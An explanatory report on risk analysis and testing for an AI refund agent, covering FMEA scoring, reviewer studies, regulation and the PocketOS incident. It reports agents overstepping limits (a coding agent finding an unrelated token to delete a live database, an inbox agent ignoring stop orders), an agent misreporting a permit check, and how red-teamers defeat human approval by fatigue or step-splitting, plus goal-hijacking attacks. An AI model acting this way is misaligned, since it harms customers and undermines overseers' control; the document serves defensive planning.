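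The team can rank only the failures it has thought of, so it should compare its rows with a published list before scoring them. Microsoft used an FMEA to produce its list of agent failures. For the first version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), Bryan, Severi and colleagues studied existing and planned agents by attacking them, reviewing their code and interviewing people who build them. They listed 27 failure modes, 10 of which occur only in agents. The other 17 also affect other AI systems but matter more when the system can act.

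Some entries describe failures an engineer might easily leave out. In one, an agent that schedules meetings across several countries has no instructions about whose time matters most and favours staff in the United States. The retailer might therefore check whether its agent demands photographs more often from customers who write poor English. In another entry, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts.

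Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive and omits ordinary model failures unless agents add something new to them. It has no entry for a routine provider outage or a renamed database field, so the retailer could check for all 27 listed failures and still miss two of its own five kinds.

In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories after a year of attacking deployed agents. The questions in the table are illustrative.

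| New category | What happens | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Someone plants instructions in a component the agent loads | Who would notice if a supplier reworded the payment tool's description? |
| Goal hijacking | Text that looks like part of the task redirects the agent's goal | Could an e-mail turn "assess this claim" into "satisfy this customer"? |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions | Does the refund agent verify who is requesting a goodwill payment? |
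| Visual attack | An image or screen contains instructions that people overlook | Could a photograph of a broken kettle contain text for the model? |
| Session contamination | Early material biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | Could a customer's first message change how the agent reads the delivery record? |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way tools connect to the agent | Could the courier's tool change how the agent uses the payment tool? |
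| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Would the agent tell a customer that refunds up to $200 need no approval? |

Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on details in the last category, which may look harmless, and that its testers could often get those details just by asking. The testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, either by wearing reviewers down with repeated requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each seemed too small to need review.

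These findings are good reasons to add rows, but they don't provide occurrence scores. Microsoft's testers were trying to break the systems, so their success rate doesn't measure how often a retailer's customers would break them. Microsoft describes the revised list as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and suggests asking, for each category, whether the failure could occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would prevent or detect it.

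### Scoring the refund agent

Traditional FMEA gives each row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how often the cause arises, and detection measures how hard the failure is to notice. A high detection score is therefore bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

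The scales below come from AWS's *Implementation guidelines for FMEA*, part of the guide by Ruiz for teams that use Amazon's cloud.

| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No effect on customers | Less than once a year | Automatic alert |
| 3–4 | Limited effect on customers | Once a year | Visible on a monitoring dashboard |
| 5–6 | Noticeable effect on customers | Monthly | Needs investigation, with some delay |
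| 7–8 | Significant effect on customers | Weekly | Needs manual investigation, with a long delay |
| 9–10 | Severe effect on customers, or disruption of the business | Daily | Customers often notice first |

AWS advises teams to adapt the scales and calibrate them against their own incidents and near misses. The occurrence scale needs the most adapting for an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day. A failure in 0.1% of cases happens daily and scores 9 or 10, as does a failure in half of all cases, so the retailer should write the measured rate next to the score.

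The worksheet below has one row for each kind of failure. The entries are illustrative, and the controls are those in the retailer's original design.

| Kind of failure | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Present control | S | O | D | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model output | Agent pays a refund that the retailer doesn't owe | It confuses two of the customer's orders | $40 lost, about five times a day | Payment interface rejects amounts above the order's price | 4 | 10 | 7 | 280 | Have software match each refund to the order in the claim |
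| Provider unavailable | Model stops answering for hours | Fault at the provider | Up to 400 cases wait | Cases queue automatically | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 | Rehearse handing urgent cases to clerks |
| Faulty integration | Agent refuses valid returns | Courier changes its date format | Customers don't get money they are owed | None | 6 | 3 | 7 | 126 | Reject dates in any unexpected format |
| Compromised credential | Intruder pays refunds to their own account | Someone steals the payment credential | $500,000 lost | $200 limit on each payment | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | Cap the daily total and refund only the original card |
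| Unintended strategy | Agent pays claims without checking them | The retailer judges it by closing time | Up to $24,000 lost a day | Supervisor approves payments above $200 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 | Change the measure and recheck a random sample |

Some of these scores have better evidence behind them than others. The rate of wrong refunds comes from the trial on past cases, but the 5 for unchecked claims is a guess until the team has tested the agent under pressure to close cases quickly. The date fault scores only 3 for occurrence because the courier might change its format once a year. But after a change, the agent could misread dates in many cases a day until someone noticed, so the severity score has to account for all of those cases.

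AWS suggests dealing first with rows that score above 200, then moving to lower scores. The retailer would start with unchecked claims and wrong refunds, and leave the $500,000 theft for later.

### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

If the retailer adds an alert that compares every payment with an open case, the detection score falls from 8 to 3 and the RPN for credential theft becomes 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Now suppose the agent sends a confirmation e-mail with the wrong delivery date about once a month, and staff can see the error on a dashboard. The RPN for that failure is 3 × 6 × 3, which is also 54.

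The scores rank failures but do not show how far apart they are, so a failure with a severity of 9 is not necessarily three times as bad as one with a severity of 3. If correcting the e-mail costs $5, a $500,000 theft is 100,000 times as expensive. If the theft happens once in five years, the e-mail error is 60 times as frequent. The RPN gives these differences in severity and frequency equal weight.

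The car industry has long known about this problem. The fourth edition of the FMEA manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US industry body, suggested that companies should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). In 2019 the group and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023).

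Action Priority uses the same three scores but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. Severity has the most influence and detection the least. The part of the table for severity 9 or 10 appears in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022):

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
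| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a High row, the team must improve the controls or write down why the current ones are adequate. It should do the same for a Medium row and may do so for a Low row. The handbook also recommends that management review any High or Medium row with a severity of 9 or 10. Panyukov and colleagues stress that the ratings set the priority of the action and do not measure the risk.

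This changes the retailer's order. Unchecked claims, wrong refunds and credential theft are all High, the outage is Medium, and the date fault is Low even though its RPN is twice the outage's. In Barsalou's clearer example of the improvement, scores of 10, 6 and 2 are High and scores of 2, 6 and 10 are Low, although both multiply to 120.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more would have required 5,141 actions, compared with 3,199 for acting only on High ratings. Of the High rows, 249 had an RPN below 100, so the older RPN rule would have missed them. All scores were equally common in the simulation, but they would not be in a real worksheet, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

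However, Action Priority rates both failures that scored 54 as Low. The theft was High when it was hard to detect, but adding an alert moved it to Low, where action is optional. That seems wrong for a payment credential, since a thief could take tens of thousands of dollars before anyone responded to the alert.

### Reversibility as a separate criterion

Detecting a failure helps only if someone can still do something about it. A wrong delivery date and an address sent to a stranger get the same detection score if staff would notice them equally quickly, even though staff can correct the date but can't take back the address.

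Syed and colleagues define their levels of deployment risk by reversibility, with the critical level for irreversible harm and the level below it for significant but recoverable harm. Microsoft similarly recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo or could affect more systems. In interviews with 35 developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues found that some apply the idea earlier, by giving an agent only actions that someone can undo.

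The retailer could add a column recording whether the organisation can undo the effect, can undo it at a cost, or cannot undo it. A rule could then override the scores. If nobody can undo a serious effect, the team has to prevent the failure or limit its size before closing the row, and better detection alone is not enough. For credential theft, that means applying the daily cap or the original-card rule, and for disclosed addresses, blocking e-mail to anyone except the customer on the order.

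A cap also lowers the severity score. Barsalou notes that better prevention and detection leave severity unchanged, and that reducing it usually takes a different design. If a $60,000 cap reduced the severity of credential theft from 9 to 7, the row would drop from High to Medium even without an alert.

### Comparing expected losses

Where a failure costs money, the retailer can replace the scores with an estimate of the average loss:

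expected loss per day = failures per day × loss per failure

If 0.5% of the 1,000 daily cases end in a wrong refund of $40, the retailer loses $200 a day (5 × $40). If someone steals the credential once in five years and takes $500,000, the average loss is about $274 a day ($500,000 ÷ 1,825 days). So theft costs more on average, although its RPN is about half that of wrong refunds.

These similar averages come from very different patterns of loss. Wrong refunds cost about $73,000 a year, and if the errors are independent, the annual total will rarely differ from that by more than a few thousand dollars. Theft costs nothing in about 82% of years (e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.82) and at least $500,000 in the rest. A manager reviewing the first two years of accounts would probably see no theft and might conclude that the control budget was too high. When a theft occurred, it would cost as much as two weeks of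 genuine refunds.

Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, is one way to include this difference. In the worst 5% of years, wrong refunds would cost about $77,000 and theft at least $500,000. A large retailer could absorb either loss and might reasonably rank the two failures by their average losses. A small retailer might not survive the theft and should rank it first even if its average loss were lower.

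The order also depends on frequencies that nobody knows well. The trial on past cases found wrong refunds in 0.4% of cases, with an upper bound of 0.65%, so their cost is probably between $160 and $260 a day. The estimate for theft is much less certain:

| Thefts of $500,000 | Average loss per day |
|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | $685 |
| Once in 5 years | $274 |
| Once in 10 years | $137 |
| Once in 20 years | $68 |

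Theft costs more than $200 a day only if it happens more often than about once in seven years, so a team that can't tell whether it happens every five years or every ten doesn't know which failure is more expensive. The team may not need to know if the same action is worthwhile across the whole range. Capping each theft at $60,000 would save about $241 a day if theft happens once in five years and $60 a day if it happens once in twenty. Either saving would probably justify a small change to the payment interface.

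More elaborate formulas do not remove this uncertainty. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues calculate a risk score by multiplying five factors, including the frequency and severity of a threat, and dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. They define effectiveness as the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. This ratio is useful for comparing two designs. For a simulated warehouse robot, it was about 1.5, and the final risk score was 2,563,283. They caution that the scores do not correspond to money or physical damage and are suitable only for comparison.

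### Causes shared by several rows

Ranking rows one at a time can understate a fault that affects many of them. For example, a new version of the refund agent's model could make the agent confuse orders more often, skip more checks and write worse summaries for the supervisor. The first two failures have separate rows, and the third weakens a control on both.

Two controls can share a weakness, just as two providers can depend on the same cloud. Suppose the payment interface and a nightly check both compare refunds with the order database, and each misses 10% of wrong refunds. If half of each control's misses happen because the order record is wrong, about 5.3% of wrong refunds will get past both, instead of the 1% expected if the controls were independent.

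To find these cases, the team can go through the worksheet again for each shared part (the model, the order database, the login service and the payment provider) and mark every row and control that would fail with it. A part that affects several rows should get its own row, with a severity based on all of them failing at once.

### A trial of automated triage

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used FMEA-style severity levels to sort problems in a running agent system that checked company documents for an audit. The researchers generated 120 bundles of ten documents for fictional manufacturers and planted one error, such as a mismatched total or date, in each of 100 bundles. They also ran clean versions of those 100, for 220 runs in all.

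Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings, rating 243 "critical" and the other 10,210 "marginal". Software sent the critical findings to people and tracked the marginal ones automatically, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because 220 of the 243 findings sent to people came from a quirk of the test set-up, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents, leaving only 23 others. The researchers' full method also includes probability and exposure, but the software sorted by severity alone because they could not estimate the other two from a single artificial system.

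The monitors could not tell runs with planted errors from clean ones. The system had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and its cross-checking step received no other documents to compare. The system reported no problems in any run, so the trial can't show whether the sorting would send real audit errors to the right people.

The invoice fault caused 10,057 of the findings, or 96%. Anyone who ranked problems by the number of alerts would have seen thousands of small faults instead of one large one. Each finding counted as marginal, which the researchers define as degraded but usable output. But the fault helped prevent the system from finding any planted error, and their definition of "critical" includes missing significant findings. Grouping the findings by cause before rating them would probably have ranked this fault first. Boston and colleagues did recognise its importance,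 and they recommend repairing such faults before measuring smaller errors.

### Whose judgement is a severity score?

Severity ratings in published work are often the authors' own opinions. Syed and colleagues describe theirs as "author-assigned illustrative assessments" and state that nobody has validated them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the example of an AI system that deceives the people who train it. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, without measurements for any of them. A retailer can use such ratings to identify failures but should not copy them into its worksheet, where they would look like data.

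The retailer's scores will depend on who gives them. When Lee and colleagues asked the IBM developers to rank five risks to their products, the most common considerations were the quality of the agent's work, users' willingness to adopt it and failures in live use. The developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and users' privacy. A team of only developers might therefore score a disclosed address lower than the customer would. Teams can also disagree with each other, as discussed in a later section.

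Each score should have a short note on its evidence, such as "12 errors in 3,000 cases" or "guess by the payments team". Each row also needs a named owner, because 15 of the 35 developers said risks in other teams' components, or outside their own role, were not fully theirs to fix.

Some of the developers gave risks lower priority when they looked easy to fix. By that reasoning, the retailer would postpone the daily cap, a small change that would limit its largest loss.

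## What should be tested before the workflow goes live?

The scores on the retailer's worksheet assume that the alert on unmatched payments, the daily cap and the supervisor's approval all work, but nobody knows whether they do until someone tests them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give an example in which a policy allows an agent only to read data, but the agent's credential also lets it write data. Their draft, written mainly for banks, proposes testing the running system against a set of minimum requirements. Failing any one of them would block approval, however good the agent's average performance.

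Some of these tests take minutes. To test the alert, an employee sends a $1 refund with the agent's credential from another computer, and the team times the response. If nobody responds, the detection score for credential theft should go back from 3 to 8.

### One test for each kind of failure

The tests below run in a copy of the retailer's systems. The details are illustrative.

| Kind of failure | Test | Pass condition |
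|---|---|---|
| Wrong model output | Replay 100 past cases in which the agent or a clerk made a costly mistake | The payment record shows no refund on a wrong order |
| Provider unavailable | Cut the connection to the model just after a payment goes through, and restore it an hour later | The customer receives exactly one payment, and urgent cases reach a clerk within 30 minutes |
| Faulty integration | Make the courier's record put the day before the month | Software rejects the record and passes the case to a clerk |
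| Compromised credential | Revoke the payment credential while the agent is working | Every copy stops working within a minute, the agent tries no other credential, and clerks can still pay refunds |
| Unintended strategy | Submit a claim that needs a warehouse inspection nobody has done, while a simulated customer presses for the money | The claim is unpaid and in a clerk's queue, with a note giving the real reason |

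The last pass condition covers the note as well as the payment because of a failure in the building-permit scenario from Jia and colleagues. The agent looked up the records, wrote in its summary that no discrepancy would block closing the permit, and then closed it even though an inspection was outstanding. The agent would have passed a test that checked only whether it had consulted the records.

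Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and once warning it about forbidden actions. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most kinds of risk. The retailer should therefore test with the exact instructions it will use in live work, because a warning used only in testing would make the agent look safer than it is.

The number of test runs needed depends on what the team is testing. For ordinary software such as the payment interface, a few well-chosen attempts can be enough, such as refunds of $200 and $200.01, or two refunds of $150 on one order. Testing an agent's behaviour takes many more. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund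 in three of five identical attempts. A single trial could have suggested that the agent always approves the refund or that it never does. The researchers recommend the mix of repeated and altered runs that they used in their own study.

### Restoring a backup and stopping the agent

A backup is also unproven until someone has restored it. The team can load the latest copy of the order database onto a separate machine, time the process, and compare the orders with the originals. If the agent pays 600 refunds a day and the backup is 12 hours old, the restored database will show about 300 paid refunds as unpaid, and the agent could pay them all again. The test passes only if staff can restore the data within a set time, say four hours, and correct those 300 records using the payment provider's list before the agent restarts. The agent's credentials must not be able to change or delete the backup.

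Stopping the agent requires a control outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, even though she had instructed it to "confirm before acting", and did not stop when she told it to. At the retailer, the stop control should pause the software that runs the agent's loop and block the agent's credential at the payment interface. To test the control, a night-shift clerk should stop the agent during a busy hour without an engineer's help. No payment should go out more than a minute after the clerk stops the agent, and every interrupted case should have a record of its last completed step.

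### How well do people review an agent's requests?

Microsoft's testers found that human approval steps often failed. Several studies have since measured how much reviewers catch, and the results are poor.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. The volunteers saw one of four displays:

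| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

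The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a supervisor normally would, which probably kept them alert.

These times give a rough idea of how many requests a person can handle. At 33 seconds each, reviewing all 8,000 of the refund agent's daily steps would take about 73 hours, and reviewing 600 payments would take 5.5 hours. If only 40 refunds a day exceed $200, reviewing those would take the supervisor 22 minutes.

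Reviewers may lose focus before they run out of time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a Claude Code session where one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a point that a reviewer spending 33 seconds per request would reach in less than half an hour. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline during a session is still hard to dismiss.

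Reviewers start approving out of habit because approving is nearly always right. If one request in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and may never learn about the exceptions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently can be critical when a decision seems to matter, which is a reason to send reviewers fewer and more important requests.

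The same trend may occur over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

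Showing a reviewer the actual tool call is safer than showing the agent's own summary, but it may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a file called "report.csv" to an approved auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file. Similarly, a $150 refund looks harmless unless the supervisor can see an earlier $150 refund on the same order.

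*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so a user who approved a routine-looking installation script also authorised whatever code was inside it.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they rarely found defects as on tasks where they often did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a better display of the agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

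The retailer can measure its own supervisors by planting errors, a method that Hsu and colleagues also recommend. Software occasionally adds a wrong request to the queue and blocks it if the supervisor approves it. If a supervisor catches all 20 planted errors, the true detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86), provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The retailer should keep planting errors after launch, spread over the whole shift. Hsu and colleagues would count an agent as supervised only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit a request and sometimes reject one. Otherwise the firm should treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

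### What enforced limits add

Suppose one of the 40 large refunds each day is wrong. A supervisor who performed like Hossain's volunteers using the best display would approve about 88 wrong refunds a year, and one who performed like Anthropic's testers would approve about 315. A payment interface that blocks any refund above the order's price would stop every wrong refund of that kind.

With the best display, the volunteers also refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the supervisor would turn away five or six honest customers a day.

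People can weaken a limit by having the agent ask for approval later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 participants set standing rules for what an agent could spend, send, delete or read. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". The agent then attempted 245 actions beyond its task. Of these, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. These participants blocked less overreach than others who reviewed every action individually. The retailer should therefore write "never" for anything it would not want a tired supervisor to approve, such as a refund to a new bank account.

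Enforced limits have their own drawbacks. Someone has to configure each new capability, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools safe but high-maintenance. Limits also can't be used to check whether a customer's kettle was really broken.

An automated reviewer can cover some of that gap. Anthropic's check, which uses a model to assess each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The check can make mistakes that a fixed limit can't, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

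A sensible approach is to enforce the rules the retailer can state exactly, have software or a second model screen everything else, and send the supervisor only a few large or unusual cases.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Tests in a copy of the systems cannot cover everything real customers do, so the agent should gain authority gradually. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Move forward when | Move back when |
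|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Record decisions on live cases while clerks handle them | The agent chooses the wrong order in fewer than 0.5% of 3,000 cases | Not applicable |
| Drafts | Prepare replies and refunds for clerks to send | Clerks who decide first, without seeing the draft, agree with 98% of a sample of 500 | Any draft contains another customer's data |
| Small reversible actions | Issue up to $20 of store credit, which the retailer can cancel for 24 hours | Wrong credits stay below 0.5% for four weeks | Wrong credits exceed 1% in any week |
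| Wider authority | Refund up to $200 to the original card, within the daily cap | Further authority needs a new analysis | Any payment breaks a rule, or a stop test fails |

Each stage leaves something untested. Nobody has a reason to deceive an agent that only observes, so good results in that stage are little evidence of how it would handle fraud. In the draft stage, clerks may start to accept whatever the agent writes, and a low edit rate would then overstate its accuracy. Some clerks should therefore make their own decision before they see the draft.

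It can also be hard to agree on which actions are reversible. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer rated 148 tools by how reversible their effects were, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The ratings matched the study's draft list for only 75 of the tools. Some disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might already have seen the result. The retailer can test whether store credit is reversible by issuing some, spending part of it and then trying to cancel it.

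A change to the system can invalidate earlier results. According to Hsu and colleagues, changes that normally do so include a new use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model or surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. For a new model, the retailer should repeat the trial on past cases and the impossible tasks. For a new tool or permission, it should also draw a new map and re-estimate what an intruder could take. In either case, the affected actions go back to the draft stage until the agent passes.

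Some changes go unnoticed, especially those a supplier makes. Princeton University's response recommends retesting at regular intervals. Hsu and colleagues suggest that approval could lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence.

### What law and official advice require

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six cyber security agencies on 1 May 2026, is the fullest official advice. The agencies are CISA, which is the US cyber security agency, the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance, which is not law, sorts the risks into five groups, illustrated here with examples from the retailer.

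| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone misuses its identity | The agent can change orders that it only needs to read |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The payment system checks permissions only when the agent starts |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unforeseen way, deceives people or follows an attacker | The agent pays claims unchecked to close them quickly |
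| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents, tools and data | One wrong order record leads to a wrong refund and a wrong stock count |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Separate logs don't show which agent requested a payment |

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and first considering whether it would be less risky to use a simpler solution or drop the task. An organisation should begin with limited access and increase the agent's independence in steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it. In an uncertain situation, the agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. The organisation should also be able to restore an earlier version of the system that is known to work.

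Besides STPA, the agencies recommend its security extension and, for investigating incidents, a related method called CAST. They advise managing all of this within existing cyber security arrangements rather than as a separate discipline.

Under a strict reading, the refund agent might not qualify, because it reads private e-mails and pays out money. The retailer could follow the advice more closely by limiting the agent to the order in the current case and sending large or disputed claims to clerks.

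Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also guidance. The country launched it on 22 January, according to its digital ministry (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The May update added advice on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In October the ministry's position was that existing guidelines already covered agents, though it was reviewing the safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026).

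A week later, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that starts with identifying risks and designing tests. IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

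In the United States, the priorities of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative are security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. NIST's general AI risk management framework is voluntary and, as Hsu and colleagues point out, sets no threshold for an agent's reliability. In April 2026, US banking regulators issued model-risk guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices.

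The EU AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk and sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, human oversight and robustness. The provider must also identify and reduce foreseeable risks and test the system against measures chosen in advance. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the requirements would cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not an ordinary refund agent. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone these requirements, so an affected company needs to check which dates now apply. Hsu and colleagues note that even where the requirements apply, the Act does not measure how reliably a deployed agent works.

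### Is this too cautious?

One could object that so much caution gives up much of the benefit of using agents. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check ship about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though those teams may have been more productive anyway.

The retailer can estimate the cost of the delay. Its clerks would need about 167 hours a day to handle 1,000 cases. If the agent's drafts halve that, an extra month in the draft stage costs about 2,500 hours of work, or $62,500 at an illustrative $25 an hour. At the $24,000 a day estimated earlier, paying every claim unchecked for two weeks would cost $336,000. The extra month is therefore worth its cost if it has at least a 19% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise have caused two weeks of such payments. That chance is plausible for a first agent, but much less so for a third month if clerks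 have found nothing wrong.

The six agencies reply that, until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. Princeton University adds in its response that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. The retailer would therefore keep much of the benefit during the draft stage.

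The reply is most convincing for actions that nobody can undo. It is weaker for small, reversible ones, because having a person approve each one is expensive and, judging by the studies of reviewers, doesn't catch much. A daily cap or an original-card rule costs little and barely slows the agent, so the retailer could keep those limits and drop many of the approvals.

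## Do these analyses catch the failures that happen?

Every control recommended so far depends on someone having thought of the failure in advance. One can judge how likely that is by asking whether an analysis could have found a failure that has already happened. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a good test because the company's founder and its hosting provider both published detailed accounts.

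### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

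On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

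Crane wrote before the recovery. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came after it.

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Crane created it to manage web domains, with no warning that it could delete data | It had account-wide access, the broadest kind, although narrower kinds existed |
| Backups | They disappeared with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters |
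| Safeguards | Nothing stood between the request and the deletion | The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface for programs did not |

Crane's claim that every Railway token has full authority is too strong, because customers could limit a token to one workspace or project. By August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* also warned that a personal token gives access to everything in the account. But Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token in Railway's settings gave it more access than the work required.

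A narrower token might not have saved the database, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists for a customer's own scripts is limited to one type of operation. If the domains belonged to the live service, a project token for managing them could probably also have deleted that service's volume.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. A forum reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, suggests that the delay does not cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it.

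### What an analyst could have found

Suppose PocketOS had analysed its coding agent in March 2026. The table gives a judgement on each contributing fault.

| Contributing fault | What would plausibly have exposed it | Could PocketOS have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a token in an unrelated file | Map: search the machine for keys | Yes |
| The token could delete volumes | Map: check what each credential permits. Test: try it on a spare volume | Yes, though Crane didn't |
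| The agent would look for another credential when blocked | Test: give it a task it can't finish within the rules | Only as a possibility |
| The agent mistook a live volume for a staging one | STPA: ask when a deletion command would be unsafe | Only as a possibility |
| The deletion took effect at once | FMEA line on deletion. Test: delete a spare volume | Yes, but one of Railway's pages could mislead |
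| The customer's backups went with the volume | FMEA line on losing the volume: ask what would compensate | Yes |
| Railway held other copies but couldn't promise recovery | Ask Railway, and rehearse a recovery with it | Not without Railway's help |

The backup problem was the easiest to find. Railway's documentation page *Backups* already included the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in February. Another customer, worried about wiping the live volume instead of a test one, had asked how to protect backups from this (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). An ordinary restore test would have missed the problem, because the backups worked as long as the volume existed. Trying to load a backup onto a separate machine would have revealed it, because Railway's backups can only be restored within the same project and environment.

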